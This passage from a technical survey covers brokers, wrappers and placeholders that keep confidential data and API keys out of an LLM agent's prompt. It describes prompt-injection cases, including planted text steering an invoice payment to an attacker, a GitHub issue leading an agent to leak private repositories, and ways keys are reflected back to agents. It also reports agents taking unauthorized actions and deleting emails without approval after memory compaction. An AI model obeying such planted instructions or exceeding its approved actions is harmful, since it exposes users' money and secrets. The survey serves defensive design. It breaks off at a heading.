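SPIDES still trusts the model and its provider, and the agent may inspect any reference ID. Agents did this 1.1 to 2.7 times per task on average, counting both confidential and untrusted values. Each time, the value entered the prompt and went to the provider.

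## What can stand in the prompt for data that is held back?

An agent that has only a reference ID can pass the stored value to a tool, but it can't base its plans on a value it knows nothing about. That is probably one reason the agents in the SPIDES tests inspected their reference IDs so often. A broker can avoid many inspections by giving the model something more useful than a bare ID. SecureClaw adds a short summary. TACIT lets the agent's code compute on the value but keeps the result from the model. SlotGuard replaces the value with a stand-in of the same shape.

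### A reference ID and a summary

When the assistant reads the $4,200 invoice through SecureClaw, the gateway stores the document and returns an ID such as `INV_42`. The ID contains nothing from the invoice, not even in encrypted form. Ma and Schmid derive it from a random number and a secret key, and only trusted parts of the broker can resolve it. The data store records five restrictions with each ID:

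- the caller that may use it
- the session in which it works
- the time at which it expires
- the version of the document it refers to
- the outside destinations for which the broker may resolve it

An attacker who controls the agent could still try to guess the ID of a document that the agent has never opened. If *N* IDs are in use and each has *κ* random bits, the chance that one of *q* guesses succeeds is at most

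*q × N / 2^κ*

Ma and Schmid require at least 128 bits. At 128 bits, a million guesses against a thousand IDs would have about a 3 in 10^30 chance of matching one.

For this invoice, the summary that comes with the ID would be "vendor A, amount $4.2k, due Friday". Fixed rules produce it without a language model, so planted text can't trick a model into revealing more. The gateway keeps at most eight fields from each record or eight items from each list, and cuts every text field to 512 characters. It also removes certain suspicious markers and replaces identifiers, such as email addresses, account numbers and web addresses, with tokens.

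This is enough for the assistant to pick the right approver and see that the invoice is urgent. But if it requests a list of 20 unpaid invoices, it sees only eight, unless the tool can return them in smaller batches. The tokens also start afresh with every read, so the assistant can't use them to tell whether two invoices it opened separately name the same bank account. With the private note, the problem is that too much can get through. A note of under 512 characters reaches the prompt nearly whole, so a company that wants to keep it out needs another rule for that field.

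### From the ID back to the document

The assistant can't email the invoice itself. It can only propose the email, which SecureClaw then handles in two stages, called preview and commit:

1. The agent proposes to send `INV_42` to the approver.
2. The gateway adds the caller, the session and everything else that affects the outcome, such as the invoice's version, and writes the complete request in a fixed format.
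3. It computes a code from the request and a secret key *k*: *h = HMAC(k, request)*. HMAC is a standard function whose output changes if any part of the request changes.
4. The policy engine allows or denies the request with that exact code.
5. The executor recomputes *h* from the request it is about to carry out. It also checks that the approval is genuine, recent and unused, that the user has confirmed the action if necessary, and that the broker may resolve the ID for this destination.
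6. If every check succeeds, the executor resolves the ID and sends the invoice.

If an attacker changes the recipient after step 4, the codes no longer match and the executor refuses the request. The same should happen if someone replaces the invoice with a new version after the policy engine has approved the request. In Ma and Schmid's test, the executor refused all 25 forged, altered or repeated requests and accepted all four valid ones.

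A refusal is a message to the model, so like any other error, it could bring confidential data back into the prompt. SecureClaw therefore builds refusals from fixed templates. They contain a reason code and a safe next step, such as saving a draft and asking for approval, but nothing from the stored document.

### How SecureClaw did in tests

Ma and Schmid ran SecureClaw with GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, on three benchmarks. They used the 496 scenarios with an attack from AgentLeak, which also tests for leaks inside a group of agents. They also used AgentDojo and 2,000 cases from Agent Security Bench (ASB), in which attackers try to make an agent take actions they choose. For comparison, they ran DRIFT, which is designed to isolate planted instructions within the agent, and Faramesh, which checks actions from outside but lets the model read everything.

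| System | AgentLeak: scenarios with a leak | AgentDojo: successful attacks | ASB: successful attacks | AgentDojo: ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 93.95% | 31.48% | 91.65% | 70.10% |
| DRIFT | 72.18% | 2.38% | 87.75% | 59.79% |
| Faramesh | 93.95% | 22.89% | 0% | 60.82% |
| SecureClaw | 3.23% | 0.64% | 0% | 60.82% |

Faramesh stopped every attack on ASB, but its leak rate on AgentLeak was exactly the same as with no defense. Checking actions did not protect data that the model had already read and passed to another agent.

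SecureClaw still leaked data in 16 of the 496 scenarios. The data appeared in the final answer in 15 and in a message between agents in one, but never in shared memory. On AgentDojo, all four successful attacks used actions that the policy allowed, most of them with a recipient or other party the attacker chose. Exact matching of requests can't catch these attacks, because the executor carried out the same requests that the policy engine had approved.

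Completion of ordinary AgentDojo tasks fell from 70.10% to 60.82%, a loss of nine tasks out of 97. Faramesh completed as many tasks as SecureClaw without hiding anything, so blocked actions may explain more of the loss than missing information does. An agent can also still finish a task after an action is blocked. In a separate sample of 50 ASB tasks, the agent completed 70% with plain refusals and 86% when the refusals came with suggested next steps.

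Some of the tasks SecureClaw completed depended on trusted code that replaced tokens with real values, both for the tools and for the benchmark's exact-match scoring. In another set of AgentDojo runs, the agent completed 55 of the 97 ordinary tasks with this step and 45 without it. An agent is likely to fail more often if a company's tools reject tokens and its broker can't fill in the real values.

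To find out which part of the system prevents leaks, Ma and Schmid switched off the reference IDs and the two-stage execution in turn, on 24 attacked AgentLeak scenarios:

| Configuration | Leaks in messages between agents | Leaks in shared memory |
|---|---|---|
| Both parts on | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Reference IDs only | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Two-stage execution only | 5 of 24 | 2 of 24 |
| Both parts off | 6 of 24 | 1 of 24 |

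The sample is too small to estimate rates precisely, but the result for messages fits the comparison with Faramesh. The reference IDs kept data out of internal channels, and two-stage execution alone made almost no difference there.

All of this assumes that the gateway knows which fields to protect. When Ma and Schmid made it miss 1% of the protected fields at random, protected values leaked in 18 of the 496 attacked scenarios. When it missed 20%, they leaked in 85. Wrongly protecting up to 20% of the harmless fields caused no leaks, and the agent still completed about 82% of tasks, which supports withholding by default, at least where a summary is available. Even a detector that found 99.2% of the protected fields missed at least one in 117 of 996 tasks.

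The main results come from one old model. On ASB, four other models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, also allowed no successful attacks in 2,000 cases each, but on AgentLeak the only other check covered 50 cases with Claude Sonnet 4. Every benchmark run used summaries in the prompt. Ma and Schmid prove that a model given only a reference ID learns practically nothing about the stored value, but they didn't run the benchmarks with IDs alone because many tasks require text the model can read.

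### Values that code can use and the model can't read

A summary always releases some information. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents TACIT, a system that releases almost none and still lets the agent work with the data. The agent writes short programs in Scala instead of calling tools one at a time. When a program reads a protected file, it gets the text inside a wrapper called `Classified`, which the program can handle but not open.

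The wrapper has an operation, `map`, that applies a function to the text inside and wraps the result again. The agent could use it to count the words in a contract or remove the names. `map` accepts only pure functions, meaning ones that can't write to a file, use the network or print. Scala's compiler enforces this by tracking what each piece of code has access to. If the agent writes a function that saves the secret text to an ordinary file, the compiler rejects the program before it runs.

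Some tasks, such as summarizing a contract, need a language model. For these, the program can send wrapped text to a quarantined model on the company's own machines, which Odersky and colleagues treat as trusted, and the answer comes back wrapped. They treat the cloud model that writes the programs as untrusted and assume it may be working for an attacker.

Anything a program prints goes both to the user's screen and back into the agent's prompt. Ordinary data appears as the same text in both places, but wrapped data appears in the prompt only as `Classified(****)`, while the user sees the content. In an example from the paper, a user asks for a summary of a secret contract and then asks how long the summary is. The agent writes working code for both requests and the user reads both answers, but the agent never sees the contract, the summary or its length.

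This suits the private note on the invoice better than a summary does. The clerk could ask whether the note mentions a problem. The assistant's program would send the note to the local model and print the answer, so the clerk would read that half the goods arrived damaged, while the cloud model would receive four asterisks. But the assistant couldn't act on the warning, because only pure functions can read what is in the wrapper. The program can't contain a rule such as "if the note reports damage, don't request approval", so the clerk has to tell the assistant to stop.

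To pay the vendor, the company would have to write a payment function that accepts a wrapped account number and make sure that the payment service's reply comes back wrapped too.

#### 131 trials with and without the wrapper

Odersky and colleagues gave agents a software project with a folder of secrets, including API keys and confidential documents. They paired each of 12 user tasks with each of 10 planted attacks, for 120 trials. In another 11 trials, the user asked for the secrets directly or pretended to have authority to see them. They ran each of two models through all 131 trials twice, once with the secrets wrapped and once with the secrets as ordinary text.

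| Model | No secret in output, wrapped | No secret in output, unwrapped | Tasks completed, wrapped | Tasks completed, unwrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 98.5% | 99.2% | 83.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 91.6% | 90.0% | 88.3% |

The completion rates cover only the 120 trials with user tasks. Without the wrapper, Claude resisted all the planted attacks but revealed secrets in response to 2 of the 11 malicious requests. MiniMax revealed them in 3 of the 120 trials with planted attacks and in response to 8 of the 11 malicious requests.

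The perfect scores follow from the design, since the wrapper has no operation that would let a program print the text to the agent. The trials mainly show that the models didn't find a vulnerability in the software. The scores without the wrapper probably overstate how well the models protected secrets, because they count only secrets in the agent's output. A model that read a key but didn't output it would presumably pass, even though its provider had received the key.

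Odersky and colleagues suggest that Claude's jump from 83.3% to 99.2% may be an artifact of their setup. Without the wrapper, Claude often ran out of time or turns, and when it noticed an attack it sometimes stopped to warn the user instead of finishing the task. The jump therefore doesn't mean that hiding data makes a model more capable.

They also tested whether writing Scala makes agents worse at ordinary work. In simulated customer service for an airline and a shop, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with Scala than with normal tool calls. On a set of real software bugs, MiniMax solved 41.7% with Scala and 43.3% without it. The customer service tools returned ordinary records, so those tests measure the effect of using Scala, but not of hiding data.

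On AgentDojo, 1 of 1,926 attacks against TACIT succeeded. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted a review in which the attacker had recommended another one, which counts as a successful attack in the benchmark. Odersky and colleagues call TACIT's completion rates comparable to those of CaMeL, an earlier system that runs the agent's plan in its own restricted version of Python. That description is too favorable to TACIT for some tasks. With the same model, o4-mini, TACIT completed 52.9% of the office tasks and CaMeL 81.4%.

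TACIT checks only Scala code. If the agent may start other programs, the compiler cannot control what they do, so the company has to limit the agent to a short list of safe commands.

#### Code without a wrapper

Many agents already process data in code, which incidentally keeps much of it out of the prompt. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* recommends the practice mainly because it saves money. To copy a meeting transcript from one service to another through tool calls, an agent has to read the whole text and write it out again. If it writes a program to do the copying, it sees only what the program prints.

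For more sensitive work, the post describes an addition similar to a broker. In its example, an agent copies customers' contact details from a spreadsheet into a sales database. If the agent's program prints the rows, software between the program and the model shows the model placeholders such as `[EMAIL_1]` and `[PHONE_1]`. The software looks up the real values when the data goes into the next tool call.

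The main difference from TACIT is that Anthropic's version lets the model see any value that the program prints and the software doesn't recognize as personal. TACIT's wrapper stays on a secret value and on everything computed from it, so a reworded summary of a secret is as well protected as the secret itself. But TACIT also needs someone to say which files are secret.

### Why blunt redaction breaks tool calls

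For names and phone numbers, a label like `[PHONE_1]` is usually enough. It works less well for coding agents because they handle file paths, web addresses and keys, whose form contains information the agent needs.

If a broker replaces every file path with the word PATH, the model can't distinguish a Python script from a PDF, and the broker can't determine which file to open when the model requests PATH. If the broker replaces a key in a configuration file with API_KEY, the model may treat the key as missing, or it may copy the label into a command that accepts only strings in a certain format.

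*SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) replaces the sensitive parts of a value with placeholders that indicate what kind of information was removed. For example, the path `/Users/alice/acme/legal/layoff_bob.pdf`, which names a user, a customer and an employee about to lose his job, becomes `[REPO_ROOT_1]/legal/[SENSITIVE_DOC_1].pdf`. The new path still shows that the file is a PDF in a legal folder, which is enough for the model to open it, move it or list what is next to it.

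SlotGuard treats keys and passwords differently, replacing each one with a random fake in the same format. The fake may therefore keep the original's length, prefix and character types. It fits wherever the original would, and the prompt contains no sign that anything is missing.

SlotGuard runs on the user's own machine and keeps a table of the real values for the current session. When the model generates a tool call, SlotGuard checks that each placeholder is in the table, has the right type and stays within the permitted folders. It then puts the real value into the call, but not into the text that goes back to the model. If the model generates a placeholder that isn't in the table, SlotGuard leaves it unchanged.

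SlotGuard also has to detect secrets that appear in pieces or in a new form. It records links between each protected value and its variants, such as a key inside a longer web address. Xia and Park describe a case from a review of agent logs that shows why tool output needs this attention. A debugging command had listed the programs running on a computer, and one program's start command contained a live key as a fallback setting. A scanner that looks for lines such as "api_key = ..." could easily have missed it.

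#### SlotGuard's experiments

Xia and Park first measured what the provider would still see. In 30 artificial sessions containing 9,229 file paths, the original text exposed 20,814 sensitive characters and SlotGuard's version exposed none. SlotGuard kept the file extension in 93.6% of the paths it rewrote.

Xia and Park also planted 852 credentials in 200 other sessions. Ordinary typed placeholders and realistic fakes on their own each leaked 23.5% of them, namely the 200 that appeared in separate pieces. SlotGuard, with its record of links, leaked none. Xia and Park built these test sets themselves, so the zeros apply to kinds of leaks they had anticipated.

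The next test checked whether agents can still work with the rewritten text. Four models attempted the same 200 tasks under four conditions. "Generic labels" are words like PATH, and "typed placeholders" combine a category with a code, following the existing tool VibeGuard.

| Model | Original text | Generic labels | Typed placeholders | SlotGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 2.5% | 38.5% | 89.5% |
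| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 2.5% | 20.5% | 98.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 2.5% | 21.5% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.5% | 2.5% | 31.5% | 93.5% |

Better models did no better with generic labels, which makes sense because the labels removed information the models needed. Typed placeholders also did surprisingly badly, considering that many products use them. But the tasks involved files and credentials in a code project, so the results are weak evidence about an assistant that mostly handles names and dates.

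In a smaller test with 12 tasks, the agent completed 83.3% with all of SlotGuard's features. Removing either the realistic fakes or the readable ends of the file paths lowered this to 50%. Xia and Park then took 40 file references from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of office work, and wrote 160 questions in which the agent only had to pick the right file, not finish the work. Three of the four models scored the same with SlotGuard as with the original text, while DeepSeek scored 7.5 points lower.

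The rewriting takes about 14 microseconds per turn, a negligible delay. An optional local model that looks for sensitive file names takes about three-quarters of a second.

SlotGuard has a narrower aim than SecureClaw. Xia and Park assume that the provider runs the model honestly but may keep the prompts, and they didn't test an attacker who tries to work out the hidden values. They also state that SlotGuard doesn't stop planted instructions from sending data out. The reason is probably how it restores the real values. SlotGuard checks a placeholder's type and folder, while SecureClaw also checks who will receive the value. If an attacker persuades the agent to send a fake key to an outside server, a broker that restores values without checking the destination would send the real key. In a test on 24 difficult inputs, SlotGuard also failed to block the path of a private login key in the administrator's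 home folder.

### When a fake value is good enough

Realistic fakes also help with ordinary text. In *SurrogateShield*, Jathanna (2026) replaced personal details in chat messages with invented ones. On 1,123 messages, the fakes scored 94.85% on a measure of similarity in meaning, compared with 81.59% for labels such as `[PERSON]`. When instructed to recover the original details from 100 messages, a model recovered none of those replaced with fakes and 1.53% of those replaced with labels. The difference is small, but the fakes at least didn't make guessing easier.

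SurrogateShield puts the real details back into the answer before the user sees it. To stop those details from reaching the model with the next message, it keeps two histories of each conversation, one with the real details for the user and one with the fakes for the model. Any broker that restores values in answers needs a similar separation.

Fake values fail when the model calculates with them. *PAAC* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who has $1,234 in the bank, owes $1,000 in rent and wants to know what will be left. If a broker changes the figures to $1,500 and $980, the model answers $520. The broker can't convert that to the correct $234, because $520 isn't in its table of replacements.

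PAAC gives the model the placeholders BALANCE and RENT instead. The model can't subtract placeholders, so it requests a call to a subtraction tool, and software on the user's device runs the calculation with the real figures. A smaller model on the device then reports the useful findings to the cloud model, again with placeholders. On three agent benchmarks, PAAC was 15% to 36% more accurate than earlier systems that divide work between a device and the cloud, and it leaked between a sixth and a half as much. The provider can still learn from the placeholder names that Alice pays rent. Yuan and colleagues accept this because the model needs that information to plan. *PlanTwin* (2026) extends the idea from single values to the whole working environment by letting the cloud model plan over an abstract copy while the real files stay on the local machine.

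*Prϵϵmpt* (Roy Chowdhury, Glukhov and colleagues, 2025) chooses a replacement based on how the value affects the model's answer. For some values, such as a card number, the answer depends only on the format, so a fake with the right number of digits is enough. For others, such as an age or a salary, the answer depends on the size of the number, so Prϵϵmpt adds random noise that keeps the value close to the original. An age of 46 might become 48 but not 19.

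In the invoice example, the account number is the first kind of data and the amount is the second. An assistant that sees $4,350 instead of $4,200 will still pick the right approver if the limit is $5,000, but it could pick the wrong one if the amount were close to the limit. The invoice also can't be paid using the altered figure, so the broker would have to insert the exact amount later.

Fakes have another drawback that the tests don't measure. If the broker fails to replace a fake with the real name, the approver gets an email about a vendor that doesn't exist and has no sign of the error. An unrestored label such as `[VENDOR_1]` would show that something is wrong. Labels are therefore safer in text that people will act on, even if the model writes slightly worse prose around them.

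### Which stand-in fits which task

| In the prompt | What the model learns | What the agent can do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference ID alone | That a value exists | Forward or store the value | Choose a step that depends on the value |
| ID and summary | Selected fields and short pieces of text | Plan around those fields | Use anything that the rules cut |
| Wrapped value | That a value exists, and its type | Transform it in code and show the user the result | Choose a step that depends on the result |
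| Placeholder with a type or shape | The value's role or format | Use the value in tool calls and calculations | Judge how large the value is or what it means |
| Realistic fake | The format | Write natural text and valid commands | Calculate or compare correctly |

The choice depends mostly on whether the data affects the agent's next step. If it does, the agent needs a small piece of information about the data, such as a yes or no from a quarantined model. For incoming email, Costa and colleagues also suggest having that model select from a short list of actions, such as scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply or forwarding the email. The agent then receives only the selected action.

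A menu works only if someone can list the possible answers beforehand. Suppose the vendor disputes the damage and the clerk asks the assistant to handle the correspondence. Each reply depends on the vendor's latest message, the delivery record and how much the company wants to keep this supplier. No list of eight fields or four options can cover that, and with a wrapper the assistant would have to manage correspondence it can't read.

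For such tasks, some model has to read the text, and the company has to decide which one. It can release the correspondence to the cloud model and still hold back the bank details, which aren't needed to settle a dispute over broken goods. This is reasonable if the company would be willing to send the same emails to the provider in any other way. Otherwise, it can have a local model write the replies and a clerk read them before they go out. Yuan and colleagues note that models on a user's device are considerably weaker at planning and complex reasoning, so the clerk would have to read the replies with some care.

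Hiding text from the planning model also becomes less worthwhile as more of the agent's decisions depend on that text. If only one of 20 decisions requires the private note, a quarantined model can read the note and return a single yes or no with little overhead. If 15 of them do, the quarantined model is making most of the decisions, and the company would do better to run the whole task on a model that is allowed to read everything.

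## How can an agent use passwords and keys that never enter its prompt?

The assistant needs the payment service's key to work but never needs to read it, so the broker can withhold the key completely, with no summary or placeholder in its place. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues at Corvic AI, 2026) describes a product built around the rule in its title.

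A leaked key can also do more damage than a leaked invoice. Most keys are bearer secrets, so anyone who holds one can use it from any machine. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) explains that coding agents usually inherit whatever keys are on the developer's computer.

Storing the key in a file or a system setting doesn't keep it out of the prompt, as the assistant that read whole configuration files showed. Programs that the agent runs can also read the key, and the model receives whatever they print, so the key has to stay out of every program the agent controls. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 17,022 skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that give an agent new abilities, and found credential leaks in 520. Of the 1,371 leaks classed as vulnerabilities rather than malice, 1,007 came from print or logging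 commands, most of them probably left over from debugging.

### One request through CapSeal

CapSeal, the credential broker by Jin and colleagues, runs on the agent's computer as a separate, trusted program. Paying the invoice through it would work like this:

1. The agent opens a session. The operating system tells the broker which program is calling, so the agent can't pretend to be another one.
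2. The agent requests a capability, a permission for one kind of action. It gives the name of the stored key and the scope it wants.
3. The broker checks the request against its policy. It can grant it, deny it or require further approval. If it grants the request, the agent gets a handle that works only in this session, expires and allows a limited number of calls.
4. The agent sends the handle with the payment details, a sequence number, a one-time random value and the time. These let the broker reject repeated or outdated requests.
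5. The broker checks the call against the scope and rejects any login header that the agent tries to supply. It then adds the real key and sends the request.
6. The broker removes credentials from the reply before it passes the rest to the agent. It also records the action in a log that reveals later changes.

Jin and colleagues illustrate the scope with a call to a language model service. The last column adapts it to the invoice:

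| Part of the scope | Published example | Invoice payment |
|---|---|---|
| Key | `OPENAI_API_KEY` | `PAYMENT_KEY` |
| Method | `POST` | `POST` |
| Host | `api.example.com` | The payment service |
| Path | `/v1/chat/completions` | `/payments` |
| Body format | `ChatCompletionRequest.v1` | One amount and one account |

The broker refuses any request whose body doesn't match the required schema. It also refuses to use the payment key on another path, such as one that changes the company's account settings. A simpler design ties each key only to a host. Gondolin, a sandbox for running agents' code, works this way by default. Code in the sandbox sees a random placeholder, which software outside replaces with the real key in requests to permitted hosts (Gondolin's *Secrets Handling*). This stops the agent from sending the key to other hosts, but the key still works for everything the permitted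 host offers.

### Stricter rules for remote commands

System administrators use SSH to run commands on other computers, and a single command can delete a database. A common way to protect an SSH key is forwarding, which connects a program to the software that holds the key. The program never sees the key, but it can have that software sign new logins with it. Jin and colleagues reject forwarding for agents because the connection is hard to restrict.

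The broker runs the command itself and returns the output. The published example allows one user on one host, accepts only commands with a fixed beginning and at most three arguments, and limits output to 2,048 bytes. The broker also compares the remote computer's identity key with a stored copy, so an attacker can't substitute a different machine under the same name. Teams that rely on forwarding have to change how they work.

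The fixed beginning of the command matters most, and in the example it is only `ssh -i`, which does little to limit what runs on the other machine. For real use, a company would want a much narrower command, such as one that displays a single log file.

### How a key comes back in a reply

The model can still learn the key if the service's reply contains it. OpenClaw, an agent platform with a similar key-replacing proxy, warns in its documentation that a permitted service can reflect credentials back to the agent. A reply can contain a working credential in several ways:

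- **Repeated headers.** Some services return the headers they received, usually to help developers find faults.
- **Error text.** An error may quote the rejected key or the full web address of the call. Some services expect the key in that address, which is one reason to follow Gondolin's advice and send keys in headers where possible.
- **Signed links.** A storage service may return a link with a built-in signature that lets anyone who has it download a file for a limited time.
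- **New tokens.** A successful login or renewal often returns a fresh access token.

In the first two cases, the broker already knows the secret and can search the reply for it. Permit.io sells a proxy that does this, and its documentation page *Security* describes what the search catches and misses. The proxy looks for the key as plain text, in two variants of base64 encoding, and as lowercase hexadecimal. If it sent the key in a web address, it also looks for the encoding used there. It misses a key that comes back in different letter case or with some characters written as JSON escape codes, such as `\u002F` for a slash. It would presumably also miss a key that the service splits into two pieces.

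If a reply is compressed or arrives in a form the proxy can't search as it streams, the proxy withholds the whole reply. This is safe, but the agent may not find out whether its request worked. An administrator can turn cleaning off for a particular key. The agent then receives any key that the service repeats, according to *Credentials & Connections*, another page of the same documentation. In its default mode for encrypted traffic, the proxy can't read the traffic, so it neither inserts keys nor cleans replies.

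Signed links and new tokens are harder to remove because the broker has never seen them. Permit.io's cleaning removes only the secret that the proxy inserted. A broker could search for anything that looks like a credential, but such a search can miss many of the kinds that services send back. The documented blind spots of the pattern scanner in *NovaFabric* (2026), a system that records agents' work, include passwords, private keys in a common file format, bearer tokens and JSON Web Tokens, a format often used for logins.

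The broker can avoid the search by handling these replies itself. Permit.io's proxy renews access tokens for services such as GitHub and Google, so the agent doesn't have to request the renewal. For a signed link, a broker could store the link and give the model a reference ID, as SecureClaw does with documents. For a payment, it could return only the status and the amount. This also keeps out secrets encoded in a way nobody anticipated, provided the service can't put free text into those two fields.

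Limiting the size of replies helps against bulk copying but is nearly useless for protecting a single key. CapSeal's 2,048-byte limit would cut off a long log or a database dump, which reduces how much the agent can collect in one call. But a 50-character key would fit within that limit 40 times over, and an agent that can repeat the command can read a long file in parts.

### The Corvic test

On September 27, 2026, Kenney and colleagues tested their company's product, Corvic Security Vault. Code written by the agent names a connector, such as the one for GitHub, and the vault adds the key to requests for that connector's host. They ran 16 probes, each with an expected result fixed in advance, and all 16 met expectations:

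- A request to GitHub succeeded although the agent's code supplied no key.
- The researchers found no key in the code's 20 environment variables, in its own copy of the request headers or in the usual places for credential files.
- Two addresses from which cloud servers can obtain credentials were unreachable.
- Three public echo services, which return whatever they receive, got no key.
- A request to OpenAI's service failed for lack of a key, so the vault didn't send GitHub's key there.

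One connector, for the economic data service FRED, didn't work, and the researchers scored it separately. FRED takes its key in the web address, but the vault was configured to send it in a header, so FRED rejected the request. The mistake revealed nothing to the agent, but it shows that a broker has to send each key the way the service accepts it.

The echo services were unauthorized destinations, so the vault never sent them a key, and they had nothing to repeat. This supports the claim that the vault sends each key only to that key's own host. It doesn't test the return path, so we still don't know what happens when an authorized service repeats the key. Kenney and colleagues could find out by registering an echo service as a connector, giving it a fake key and checking what the agent receives.

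Kenney and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test redirects, the capture of renewed tokens or an attacker who controls a configured destination. Their search for leaked keys relied on known patterns, so it could have missed an unfamiliar format. The product's own makers ran the test, using 16 probes, so it is only a check that the vault basically works, and the paper doesn't claim more.

### What Jin and colleagues ran

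Jin and colleagues compared CapSeal with two baselines that give the agent the key directly. In their scripted scenarios, each prompt contained an ordinary request, a request for the key, or an attempt to use the key outside its scope.

| Measure | Baselines | CapSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Web service key revealed | 100% | 0% |
| SSH key revealed | 0% | 0% |
| Key used outside its scope | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary requests completed | 100% | 100% |

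Only the first row shows a benefit. Nobody managed to use a key outside its scope even without CapSeal, so the third row is no evidence that its scope checks help. They quite likely do, since ordinary software makes the comparison, but it would take a harder test to show it. None of the scenarios has an authorized service repeat the key, so CapSeal's cleaning of replies is untested, as is Corvic's return path.

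The scenarios cover only part of the "evaluation plan" for prompt injection, tool misuse and SSH abuse promised in the abstract. Jin and colleagues leave attacks through poisoned tool descriptions for an extension experiment and report no results for them. They also haven't tested SSH on real remote hosts.

In 500 trials of each kind of request, CapSeal added a median delay of 0.149 milliseconds to a web request and 0.208 milliseconds to an SSH command. Both targets were on the local machine, no model was involved, and the SSH figure excludes login time. A broker elsewhere on the network would add more delay, though probably still little compared with a model call.

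A November survey, *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), still lists credential brokers and stronger controls on output among open research problems. It also notes a lack of benchmarks that measure leaks under realistic development conditions.

### Tokens that expire or work in only one place

One option is to give the agent a limited credential. *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026) proposes a broker that uses the long-lived key to obtain a short-lived token with narrow permissions, which the agent then uses to call the service directly. The proposal is an individual Internet-Draft that expired in September, not a standard.

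Hartman prefers short-lived tokens to a proxy like CapSeal because a proxy has to handle every call. It can become a bottleneck, it has to support each service's format, and work stops if it fails. He doesn't dispute that a proxy isolates the key better, and he keeps one for services that can't issue short-lived tokens.

A token in the agent's memory can end up in a prompt, so the design tries to make a leaked token useless. The token in Hartman's example expires after 60 seconds. The thieves in the Dragos experiment tried some stolen keys within hours, by which time such a token would have expired. The token can also be bound to a private key, so that each call needs a fresh signature made with that key. A thief who also copies the private key can get around this.

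Ganesan objects that vaults and proxies only hide bearer secrets, which anyone who gets them can still use. He would instead keep a private key in secure hardware, under the control of a separate program that the agent can't read. This is convincing for services that accept such keys, but he hasn't built a full implementation. Many services accept only an ordinary bearer key, and a company still needs a proxy for those.

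Any broker that stores many keys also becomes a target. Hartman describes how, in March 2026, attackers compromised LiteLLM, a gateway that holds companies' keys for AI services. They added code to its packages that stole credentials from the machines where it ran. Permit.io's proxy stores its keys unencrypted unless the operator turns on a separate vault, so a company should check that setting before storing real keys there.

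### What a hidden key can still do

An attacker who can steer the agent may not need the key. In the invoice case, planted text could lead the assistant to request a $4,200 payment to the attacker's account. The request would have the correct method, host and path, and its body would contain one amount and one account, as the schema requires. So the broker would add the real key and send the money. Vercel's *Security boundaries in agentic architectures* notes that generated code can likewise make unexpected calls with a key it can't read.

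Ganesan describes a case from 2025 in which an attacker posted a malicious issue in a public GitHub repository, and an agent that read it copied the contents of private repositories into a public pull request. The agent's token gave access to every repository the user could reach. Hiding the token from the model would not have prevented the theft, but limiting the token to the public repository would have.

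Kenney and colleagues use their own judgment to rate the risk from several threats before and after adding a vault, on a scale that goes up to 25. Their rating for a key pasted into a prompt falls from 25 to 4, and their rating for planted instructions falls from 25 to 12. The rating for a connector with too many permissions falls only from 20 to 15.

The payment therefore needs a rule about its content, such as the one in *Trident* that accepts an account number only from a vendor record. Some actions also need a person's approval. In Ganesan's design, the approver sees a summary of the exact action on their own device and signs it. The signature can't authorize a different payment.

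Permit.io offers another, optional safeguard: the agent has to describe its task in exactly twelve words, and the proxy blocks it if the description changes sharply. This may catch a careless attack, but an attacker who controls the agent could presumably repeat the old description. For a similar reason, Hartman's draft forbids brokers from basing approval on the agent's own explanation, which is kept only for later investigation.

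An agent's permission to read data needs as much care as its permission to make payments. If the agent can use a hidden key to run any search in the accounts system, it can fetch every vendor's bank details. The broker therefore still has to apply its labels and scope to the results.

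## How does the rule hold in memory and in later tasks?

The labels in FIDES last for one task, but an agent's saved notes and the records of the services it uses last much longer. If the accounts assistant saves a vendor's bank details without their label, the broker has no label to check when a later task retrieves them, and the account number enters the prompt as ordinary text.

### How data loses its label

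*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) describes a typical case. On day 1, an agent reads a confidential revenue forecast and saves it to memory. On day 4, the user asks for an operations report, and the agent retrieves the note and copies the forecast into the report. The paper's tracking system, NeuroTaint, can follow the forecast because it saves its records with the first session and reloads them in the later session.

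Many memory systems make the problem worse by condensing old conversations into short facts, a step called consolidation. Zhan and Guo (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, tested seven consolidation methods with seven models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, consolidation kept a claim but dropped the limits on its use. Agents that relied on such memories took unauthorized actions 50.3% of the time on average. These limits concerned how far to trust a claim, not who may read it, but a remark like "for the payment service only" could easily disappear in the same way.

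Compaction, which shortens a long conversation, also drops rules. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) tested how often compaction keeps users' side constraints, such as an instruction to ask before deleting anything. No method kept more than 28.6% of the constraints taken from real coding sessions. In one example, an agent deleted ten emails without approval after compaction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that compaction drops instructions about how to work and what not to do six times more often than descriptions of what to build. *Governance Decay* (2026) reports that an attacker can make compaction delete a particular rule. A rule such as "never put bank details in a message" is therefore safer in the broker, where compaction cannot remove it.

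The summary needs a label too. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, point out that a single untrusted result marks the whole summary as untrusted if the summary takes the lowest trust label of any turn. Confidentiality labels have the same problem. An agent can avoid it by summarizing differently labeled turns separately, or by recording a source for each claim. It can also replace old tool results with placeholders instead of summarizing them, which worked as well as summaries on a set of software tasks and cost less. A broker could use reference IDs as these placeholders. The broker can't track individual claims in an encrypted summary like the one Codex receives, so it has to give that summary the combined label of everything that went into it.

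### GAAP's stores and questions

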